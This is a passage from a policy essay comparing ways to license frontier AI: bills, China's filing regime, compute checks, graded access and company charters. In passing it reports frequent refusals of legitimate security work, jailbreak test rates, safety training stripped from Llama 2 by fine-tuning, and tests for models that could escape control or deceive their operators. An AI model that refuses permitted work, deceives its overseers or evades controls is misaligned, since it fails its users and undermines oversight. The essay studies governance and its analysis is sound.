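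Carpenter and Ezell also worry that there could be too many developers to supervise and that companies could falsify their results. *Certified Safe* expresses little concern about the number of developers, since so few can afford to build a frontier model, and reaches no conclusion about fraud. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They point out that a company does more testing when the regulator's standard for release is higher than its own, and they want governments to learn from lighter kinds of AI regulation while the tests improve.

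The aircraft analogy has a similar weakness. The FAA can be exact about emergency lights because engineers understand them and have investigated many accidents. The first AI certification basis would draw on little such experience. *Certified Safe* accepts that early versions should rely more on broad principles than on exact rules, which would leave much to the board's judgment.

### A compulsory test without a pass mark

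On September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had announced the 2023 licensing framework, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution of Congress.

The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program that tests these systems, partly in secret. The testers would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary. They would have to attack the system at least as skillfully as they expected real users to. They would also have to assess how likely it is to seriously erode civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which is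 hard to determine by questioning a model.

Larkfield would have to take part and provide whatever the program needed, which could include L5's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. If Larkfield handed over the weights, the department would hold another copy, so its security would matter as much as Larkfield's. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. The bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations, with no maximum. At the minimum rate, a company would owe $100 million after 100 days, about what it cost to train a leading model in 2024.

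In substance, the bill makes testing and disclosure compulsory. It resembles a license, but the department would have no stated power to refuse L5 because of its test results. Even if the department formally reported to Larkfield that L5 could help someone build a biological weapon, Larkfield could release the model the same day, as long as it had taken part and handed over what the department wanted. The bill also doesn't clearly require the tests to finish before release.

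In practice the department might have more power than that. An official who wanted to delay L5 could keep asking for material, and Larkfield would risk a fine of a million dollars a day if it went ahead before answering. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) describes the bill as regulation in practice, even though the bill grants no formal oversight power. The *Review* predicts that active regulation will follow and notes that the bill provides no new funding.

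Testing under the bill is meant to prepare for a permanent system. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the Secretary would have to recommend such a system to Congress, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. The program would also prepare options as drastic as nationalization in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Belfield's staged approach follows the same logic, but under S. 2938 officials would spend the early years reading test results instead of notices, which seems better preparation for a regulator that may one day have to refuse a model.

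The ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives access to someone outside its custody, so Larkfield's staff could use L5 without restriction. The duty to take part starts earlier, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records it as proposed but not enacted.

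### Licensing uses instead of models

Malgieri and Pasquale would extend licensing beyond frontier models to high-risk uses of AI, such as those in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, regardless of compute. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) had already proposed presuming that high-risk models are unlawful until the developer proves otherwise. In the 2023 version, a provider would need a public authority's approval before selling its system and would have to show that the system was secure, accurate, appropriate, non-discriminatory and correctable. At least a summary of the justification should be public. By contrast, European Union law lets many providers of high-risk systems do the required assessment themselves.

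One of Malgieri and Pasquale's examples shows why they would license the use. Researchers studied people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease, and found tremors in their earlier mouse movements that no human observer could have noticed. A doctor could use the finding to offer early treatment, and an employer could use it to reject an applicant. Malgieri and Pasquale would license the doctor's use and forbid the employer's. They say a government might likewise license a facial recognition database of terrorists but refuse to let officials use the technology to catch speeding drivers.

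Supporters of licensing deployment find a precedent in finance. American law already forbids lenders to use characteristics such as race, sex or religion to score a customer's creditworthiness. A license would require the company to prove that it complied before it scored anyone, so rejected customers wouldn't have to discover the violation later.

Licensing L5 alone can't account for these distinctions, because the same model may be acceptable in a clinic and unacceptable in a benefits office. But licensing uses is a poor defense against catastrophic misuse, since a terrorist won't apply for a license. Someone worried about both problems might want both kinds of license. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, two advocacy groups, support a tiered federal regime that covers general-purpose AI as well as high-risk uses of narrower systems.

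The main difficulty is the number of companies that would have to apply for a license. Thousands use AI to sort job applications, while only a handful build frontier models. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. In 2022 they thought the rules might never need to reach smaller firms. By 2023 they were less willing to exempt small firms, because a start-up that scores students or classifies people by their biometric data can do serious harm. They preferred to give small firms lighter duties.

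They also suggest that a provider might have to show that its system is fair and accurate once it is used by, or affects, more than a million people. That would make the scheme manageable, but it would also let a company expose the first million people to the system without having to justify it. Counting older systems as already licensed, which they allow, would create the same problem, because the systems whose failures they describe would escape review.

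### China's filing system

China already has a system that works much like a deployment license. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the requirement covers general-purpose chatbots. The measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt, as supporters of deployment licenses elsewhere would want.

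A developer first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the file and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national office for further review. The regulator publishes the names of the services that complete the process. A company that builds its product on an already filed model usually only has to complete a simpler local registration. The regulator counted 302 completed filings at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

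The tests are mostly about what a model says. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringements of privacy and other rights. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of at least 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

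In practice this works as a license, although the written rules are closer to registration. The 2022 algorithm rules, on which Article 17 relies, give a provider ten working days after launch to file. But for generative AI, officials review the service before launch and can hold it back by asking for changes or not completing the filing. The conditions of the license depend heavily on what officials choose to ask for.

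The system shows that a regulator can review hundreds of services without stopping a fast-moving industry. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could judge catastrophic risks as quickly. A 90 percent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen.

Chinese institutions have begun to discuss other kinds of test. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent as well as foreign universities, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm might be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements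 for controlling deployment.

### Open weights: the first permission is the last

A deployment license normally lets the agency reverse its decision, for example by ordering Larkfield to switch L5 off if someone discovers a dangerous ability. But nobody can recall published weights, so most of the last stage in *Certified Safe* stops working once Larkfield has released them. The agency could keep retesting L5 and learn that it had made a mistake, but it couldn't correct the mistake.

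So the agency has to be stricter at the start. *Certified Safe* says testers should use whatever methods a model's users will have. People who download weights can retrain them, and researchers have removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 this way with little effort. If Larkfield applied to publish L5, the agency would therefore have to assess what the model could do without its safeguards. The same weights might pass easily as a hosted service but fail as a download.

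The agency would also have to guess how much more capable a model will become after its release. A new way of connecting models to tools could make L5 more capable two years later. The agency can wait and see with a hosted model, but with open weights it needs a safety margin large enough to cover improvements nobody has invented yet, and it has no good way to work out how large that is.

A sensible compromise is to license the hosted service first and consider licensing the release of the weights after some months of experience. Larkfield would learn how people misuse L5 while it could still withdraw the service. The delay hurts researchers and small companies that rely on open models. It also weakens the promise that a deployment license leaves research free, because some scientists need published weights for their work.

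S. 2938 would count an open-source release as deployment, so Larkfield couldn't avoid the testing program by giving L5 away. China's measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and publishing weights is not in itself such a service. An American licensing requirement could stop Larkfield from publishing L5, but it would achieve much less if a foreign developer had already published an equally capable model. The agency would have to decide how much danger L5 added, which may be very little, and could end up approving a model it considered unsafe on the grounds that the alternatives were no safer.

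### Updates: deciding which change needs a new license

Hosted models raise the opposite problem, because their developers can change them at any time. If L5's license covered every later version, Larkfield could get a cautious model approved and make it much less cautious the following week. If every change needed a new license, Larkfield would have to leave a known flaw in place while waiting for permission to fix it. If Larkfield updated L5 every two weeks and each review took 30 days, it would finish two more updates before the agency approved the first.

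Sorting updates by the compute they use doesn't work. Retraining L5 with 10^24 operations, about a third of 1 percent of its original training compute, might improve its Portuguese or strip out its safeguards. Some important changes use no training compute. Larkfield could connect L5 to a laboratory robot without changing the model's weights.

*Certified Safe* lets a developer make safety repairs without interrupting the service. Larkfield would notify the agency before retraining L5 against a threat, then repeat some of the tests, the number depending on how significant the change was. This is sensible because repairs are often urgent. But someone has to decide how significant the change is before the new version has been tested, and Larkfield will usually know the most about it and have the strongest reason to call it minor. New uses are easier to handle because the deployment card permits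 only the uses it lists. Larkfield would need approval for the laboratory robot unless the card already allowed it.

The 737 MAX shows how a lighter review for minor changes can go wrong. Boeing presented the plane as a variant of a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the FAA approved it as one. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to it with little new training, and it persuaded the FAA to waive a modern requirement for crew alerts. New flight-control software then played a part in both of the plane's fatal crashes. If new AI models needed a long review and updates didn't, developers would have a similar reason to call as many changes as possible updates.

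American medical device law has a more promising approach. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. L5's license could work the same way. It might let Larkfield retrain the model on new data as long as its scores on tests of dangerous abilities stayed below stated limits, and require a new license if a score exceeded a limit or the model was offered to a new kind of user. The agency would make the difficult judgment once, in advance, and most updates could go out the same day. But the limits could cover only abilities the agency already knew how to measure, so an update that created an unfamiliar danger could pass every test in the plan.

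S. 2938 leaves the question largely open. It defines an AI system as a particular "model, program, or tool", which could make every new version a separate system. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, but doesn't define a substantial modification. Officials would have to decide what counts as one, and until they did, Larkfield wouldn't know whether a routine update to L5 could cost it a million dollars a day.

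## The case for licensing sale and access

A regulator could allow L5 to exist and control who gets it, rather than letting everyone use it or nobody. Prescription drugs work this way. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, and a doctor decides which patients can buy it. A deployment license is like the FDA's decision, and an access license is like the prescription.

An access license could apply to computing power, which Larkfield needs before L5 exists, or to something a finished model can do, such as the protein design that Teller wants. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), divides a full licensing system into hardware, creation and proliferation. Hardware licensing controls who gets the chips, creation licensing covers training, and proliferation licensing covers any spread of a finished model, including a sale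 to one customer or a public release.

LawAI concludes that the government would need new legislation to build the whole system, but part of the hardware license already exists. American companies need an export license to sell advanced chips to China, but they don't need a license to buy any number of the same chips at home.

### Licensing chips and data centers

Chips are easier to control than software because nobody can copy them. But a license to sell them applies only at the time of sale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that an exporter can't take a chip back or control what the buyer does with it. A foreign buyer can also combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

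Licensing large holdings of chips, or the data centers that house them, would give the authority continuing power over their owners. An owner would need a license to operate above a certain capacity, and could lose it for failing to record who used the machines or for turning inspectors away. ControlAI's compute license is a version of this.

A data center license also helps with internal use, because Larkfield's staff would still run L5 on Northgate's machines. Northgate would have records of how large the jobs were and how long they lasted, and it could lose its own license if it covered up for a customer. If Larkfield owns its data center, that independent check disappears, and a company reporting on itself is a much weaker safeguard. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to monitor their own computing the way Northgate would monitor a customer's, though they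 leave this to further research.

Northgate would know how much computing power L5 used but not what L5 can do, so licensing computing power is most useful alongside another rule. It can reveal a developer who should have applied for a training license, and it gives the authority a second company to contact when it needs to stop a run.

### Identity checks in the cloud

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying certain advanced chips but not from renting them over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim propose borrowing banking's "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to establish a client's identity before providing certain services.

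A cloud company would check any customer who used more than a set amount of computing. It would look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who matched risk profiles set by the government. The government could then require the company to refuse them service. Usage is easy to measure because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. At the speed used in earlier examples, one chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer Northgate had billed for about 56 million chip-hours would have passed 10^26 operations. Northgate could work this out without looking at the customer's code or data.

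Renting out a chip also leaves the owner with much more control than selling it. Northgate can limit or cut off a customer's computing at any time. Egan and Heim therefore prefer targeted limits to a ban on all Chinese cloud customers, which they think would push China toward its own technology or other suppliers.

If Northgate can start a job as soon as it has checked the customer's identity documents, the scheme is a kind of registration run by a private company. It becomes an access license if large customers must wait for the government's consent.

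Customers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a training run. Larkfield might divide L5's 3 × 10^26 operations equally among four cloud companies, each of which would see only 7.5 × 10^25. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information to prevent this, and they ask the government to explain how companies can share it without breaking antitrust law. Splitting a run is difficult when the chips must constantly exchange data. But Ansari (2026), of the University of Chester, notes in *Beyond Training* that newer methods need much less communication between sites.

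Ansari also reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. In two years a developer could use about 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model. Egan and Heim would have the government revise the threshold regularly, but each lower threshold would cover more customers who aren't building anything dangerous.

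### What S. 5616 would have required

In December 2024 U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which covered both computing power and deployment. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

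For computing power, the bill was closer to registration than to a license. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to follow identity standards for foreign customers, collecting at least the customer's name, its internet address where relevant, where it would use the product, and who really owned it. They would also have had to report any customer or transaction that might threaten national security. But they wouldn't have needed permission for a sale, and the office would have had no express power to stop one.

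The identity rule was too narrow because the bill treated any company organized under American law as American, so a Chinese firm could have avoided the check by renting through a Delaware subsidiary. The rule may also have been too broad, since it set no minimum amount of computing and a foreign student renting a small server might have had to go through the check.

Data center owners would have had to report the location and ownership of any site with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, a thousand times ControlAI's threshold. The 20,000-chip cluster from earlier examples sustains 10^19. Even if its theoretical capacity were several times higher, its owner would not have had to report it, although the cluster could reach the bill's threshold for a frontier model in 116 days.

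The rules on deployment were much stricter. They applied to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for certain dangerous fields such as biology or hacking. A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation the office designed, then submitted the results. The office could have reviewed the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. If it found that the developer hadn't reduced those risks enough, it could have prohibited deployment. The developer could have requested another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

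Unlike S. 2938, this bill let officials block deployment. But this power was a veto and not quite a license, because deployment became unlawful only after the office prohibited it. The bill didn't clearly require Larkfield to wait for the review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. If the office had missed its deadline, L5 would not have been prohibited. The 1938 drug law had much the same weakness.

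The bill also did not provide for limited access. It defined deployment as any access outside the developer's custody, so lending L5 to fifty vetted hospitals would have triggered the same duties as offering it to the public. The office could prohibit deployment but had no express power to approve some customers and refuse others.

### Graded access to a model

Under graded access, a developer offers most of a model's abilities to everyone and reserves the dangerous ones for customers who qualify. These customers must identify themselves and state their purpose, and can lose access if they do something else. For example, Teller might get permission to use L5's protein design for a cancer drug. If someone used Teller's account to ask about toxins, Larkfield could suspend it the same day. This works only while L5 runs on machines that Larkfield or a close partner controls.

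AI companies started doing this themselves in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defense, for example to scan their own code and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Amazon resold access through its cloud, but only to organizations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

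In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later the company released a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that it blocked some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and sent them to an older model. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of cyber access that security teams could apply for. By the time of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, later in the year, it was offering one underlying model as Fable 5.2 for the public, with extra safeguards, and as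 Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, it said that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It planned to release the model more widely but limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. More defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue program. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the American government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

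These graded access programs aren't licenses, because the companies chose the customers and could change the rules whenever they liked. A competitor could also sell the same capabilities to anyone. Graded access would become a license only if a law forbade developers from supplying specified capabilities without a public authority's permission.

The authority could approve each customer itself or license the developer to choose customers under public rules. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Spending two hours on each of 200,000 applicants would occupy about 200 officials for a year, and investigating an unfamiliar foreign company may take longer. Licensing the developer and auditing a sample of its choices would probably be more practical, with officials handling the hardest cases.

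### What is technically ready

Much of the technology for graded access already exists. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model after training, mainly using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For 15 of them, at least one major provider had the underlying technology in commercial use. The 15 included identifying account holders, limiting access by customer and suspending an account.

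The existing systems may not satisfy a regulator, however. Ansari distinguishes the companies' account checks from the full identity checks that banking rules require. OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers depend on how much a customer has paid, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000 that a criminal could meet. When the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to keep foreigners off Anthropic's newest models, the company couldn't limit access to American citizens only and disabled the models worldwide, Mondaq reports.

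A model's customers are also harder to check than those who rent computing power for training. A few large companies rent clusters for months at a time, whereas a model may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring each request can reveal what a person is working on. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and some customers with confidential code will dislike that.

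Ansari also rated the 20 methods against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and only three against users with the resources of a state. None was adequate if a state-level opponent operated the model, since most of the controls rely on an honest operator.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed with five, and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings are still decent evidence that a government could soon require cooperative companies to use graded access, and that this requirement would do more against ordinary criminals than against foreign intelligence services.

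### How much defenders gain

Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity by June 2026. Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update, including people without access to Mythos. If the only choices had been to release the model to everyone or to no one, defenders would have had either no head start over attackers or no help from the model.

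Reserving a few abilities may also take little away from the public. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on one test of scientific research tasks, and that the gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Security professionals without special access lose more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were getting frequent refusals from frontier models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

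The number of flaws found overstates the gain, because someone still has to fix them. Anthropic itself says checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organizations expect attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, at least in the near term.

Graded access also depends on the safeguards in the public version. If they only block dangerous abilities that the model still has, someone who can get around them doesn't need to apply for access. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real rate of successful misuse could be much lower than the remaining 8.5 percent, because OpenAI has other defenses, including classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk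 accounts. But before licensing a restricted version of L5, an authority would still have to test how well Larkfield's safeguards block the dangerous abilities in the public version.

### Resale and stolen accounts

A customer with a license could share its access or sell it. The same problem arises with computing power, because a company that passes Northgate's identity check could sublet its chips to one that would fail. A license could forbid this and require developers and cloud companies to look for unusual patterns of use, but they may find it hard to tell a reseller from a customer with many employees.

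Developers can reduce the risk by limiting what customers can get from a model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes tools in which Mythos gives the user only certain results, such as a flaw or a patch, and refuses to carry out an attack. A stolen account for such a tool is less dangerous than full access to Mythos, but it isn't harmless, because attackers would pay for a list of unfixed flaws.

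Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on April 23 that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was located. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access at the time of the report. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

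Adding customers makes such leaks more likely. If each organization had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 percent with 50 organizations and 87 percent with 200. With hundreds of thousands, a leak would be almost certain. The authority would have to plan for leaks, for example by requiring a separate login for each employee and quick reports of suspicious activity. Anthropic can at least close a stolen account once it notices the theft, which it can't do with stolen weights.

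### Open-weight substitutes

An access license for Mythos is of little use once someone publishes the weights of a model equally good at hacking. Ansari notes that no shared system exists for monitoring models that run on people's own machines. American export rules wouldn't fill this gap, because they generally exempt published software, as LawAI explains.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, restricting access gives defenders a head start of perhaps a year. That is still valuable for software, since a patch made during that year keeps working after attackers catch up. It would be less valuable for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the head start lasts.

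Licensing computing power has a different weakness. People can skip training if an existing open-weight model is good enough for their purpose, and a threshold set for training runs may not cover the much smaller amount of computing needed to use that model. Anyone training the next frontier model would still need the hardware, which open weights don't replace.

### Who chooses the customers

Graded access gives a large advantage to whoever gets access early. Axios reported in June that AI companies were helping decide which defenders could use the most advanced cyber tools. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and competitors without Mythos could reasonably have complained. OpenAI also has a commercial interest. Fortune reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

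If the aim is to fix the most important software first, it makes sense to choose organizations by how many people an attack on them could affect. But this leaves out small hospitals and local banks, which may have few security staff. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months, partly for local governments, community banks and nonprofits. This helps with the cost, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

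A public license could make the selection fairer. The authority could publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal, much as S. 5616 would have done for developers. It might need to keep the list of approved customers secret so that thieves don't learn whose accounts to target. But officials can have favorites just as companies do, and secrecy would make favoritism harder to detect. A refused applicant should therefore be able to appeal to someone outside the authority who can see the full list.

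## The case for licensing companies or their auditors instead of models

Most of the licenses described so far depend on deciding what counts as one model. Larkfield will retrain L5, connect it to tools and use it to help build a successor, and someone has to decide which of these steps needs new permission. A company license avoids much of this problem, because it covers whatever the company is building. Bank supervisors similarly check that a bank has enough capital and sound controls, rather than approving each loan, and they can close a bank that falls short. Another option is to license the private auditors who examine AI companies, so that the government supervises a few auditors instead of every model.

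### Why one model is a poor unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers and focus less on individual models. One reason is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, learned to work through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when given longer to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at math and coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress no longer comes from scale alone, regulators lose the ability to follow it through chips and electricity and to roughly predict what a training run will produce.

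Compute is also getting harder to count. Larkfield might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a checkpoint, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computing counts. A model that keeps learning after its release might add to its total for as long as anyone uses it. L5 could even discover a better design that lets Larkfield train an equally capable successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but the answers would be intricate and might differ from state to state. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

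Much of the danger also comes from the company rather than from any single model. A thief might steal Larkfield's training methods instead of its weights. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor L5, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. No test of L5 would reveal any of this. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose L5 is a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, and an older, weaker Larkfield model knows something about them. A regulator could reasonably pass each model and still miss what the two can do together.

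Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A manufacturer usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure in a bank's controls can make a safe product risky overnight. The bank comparison suits hosted models, which need constant protection against new attacks, but published weights, which nobody can recall, are more like pills.

A company-wide rule also makes updates easier to handle. Larkfield could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the models it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. Someone would still have to judge what "much more" means, but no legal duty would depend on whether an updated L5 counts as a new model.

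### Which companies would be covered

The sample law in Ball and Ramakrishnan covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also consider counting only spending on compute, or combining a spending test with a compute threshold. In a hybrid version, one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law, including the parts of its business unrelated to that model.

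Their paper is mostly about whom the law should cover. It lists possible duties without choosing among them, and it doesn't endorse a license. The lightest duty is disclosure. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or an outside audit before especially risky decisions. The strictest model they mention is the supervision of nuclear plants, with operating licenses and continuous inspections. Someone who already favors licensing can use their argument to justify licensing the company, but the argument isn't a reason to require a license in the first place.

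Ball and Ramakrishnan admit two limits. The first is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. They think courts and regulators could deal with this, since banking and labor law already treat some related companies as one, and only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so such a split would be easy to notice. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those companies, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

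### A federal charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. Under the framework she released on October 1, 2026, companies that broke the terms of their charters would have to shut down. Her office's statement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes the framework as a combination of national bank charters and the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

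Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Jayapal's proposal. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every company would need new approval every ten years. Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with the rules.

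The vote in Congress has a closer precedent in the First Bank of the United States than in modern bank charters. Congress chartered the First Bank in 1791 for 20 years, and it closed in 1811 after its renewal failed by a single vote in each chamber. Since 1863 a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, has chartered national banks, and their charters no longer expire. Part of the appeal of a vote in Congress is that it would make the largest AI companies answer to elected politicians. But members of Congress are badly placed to assess Larkfield's security, and Larkfield would have a strong incentive to lobby them. The company might also have to close because Congress was too busy or divided to vote.

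The threshold would cover many more companies than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because it is based on a company's value rather than its spending. A start-up that sells a tenth of its shares for $100 million is worth $1 billion on paper, even if it has never trained a model.

Jayapal would also let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. When asked on December 1, she agreed that Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. She aims to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. The separation might also help with safety by preserving the independent check that disappears when a developer owns its data center.

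The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill, although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls it one. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", which matters a lot because chartered companies could not own pharmaceutical businesses, for example. If retraining L5 on its own data made Teller an AI company, Teller would have to give up either the model or its drug business.

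A company with a charter would still need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, which would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities. Inspectors could also order a system shut down. In an op-ed, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal says the law would ban deploying models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. Larkfield would therefore need a charter to operate and separate approval to release L5.

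### The FRONTIER Act: licensing the auditor

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with four colleagues. It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, which the two had published in June as a 269-page discussion draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

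The bill would license the private bodies that check companies like Larkfield, called independent verification organizations, and make the biggest developers hire one. It would not require Larkfield itself to get a license. A developer's duties depend on its size, and each tier in the table adds duties to those of the tier above it. The money figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

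| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check this every year; register |
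| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion developing AI | Hire a licensed verification organization |

The registration duty looks a bit like a license, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. It would owe $10,000 for each day it broke this rule. But the statement mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact, and the government has no stated power to reject an accurate one.

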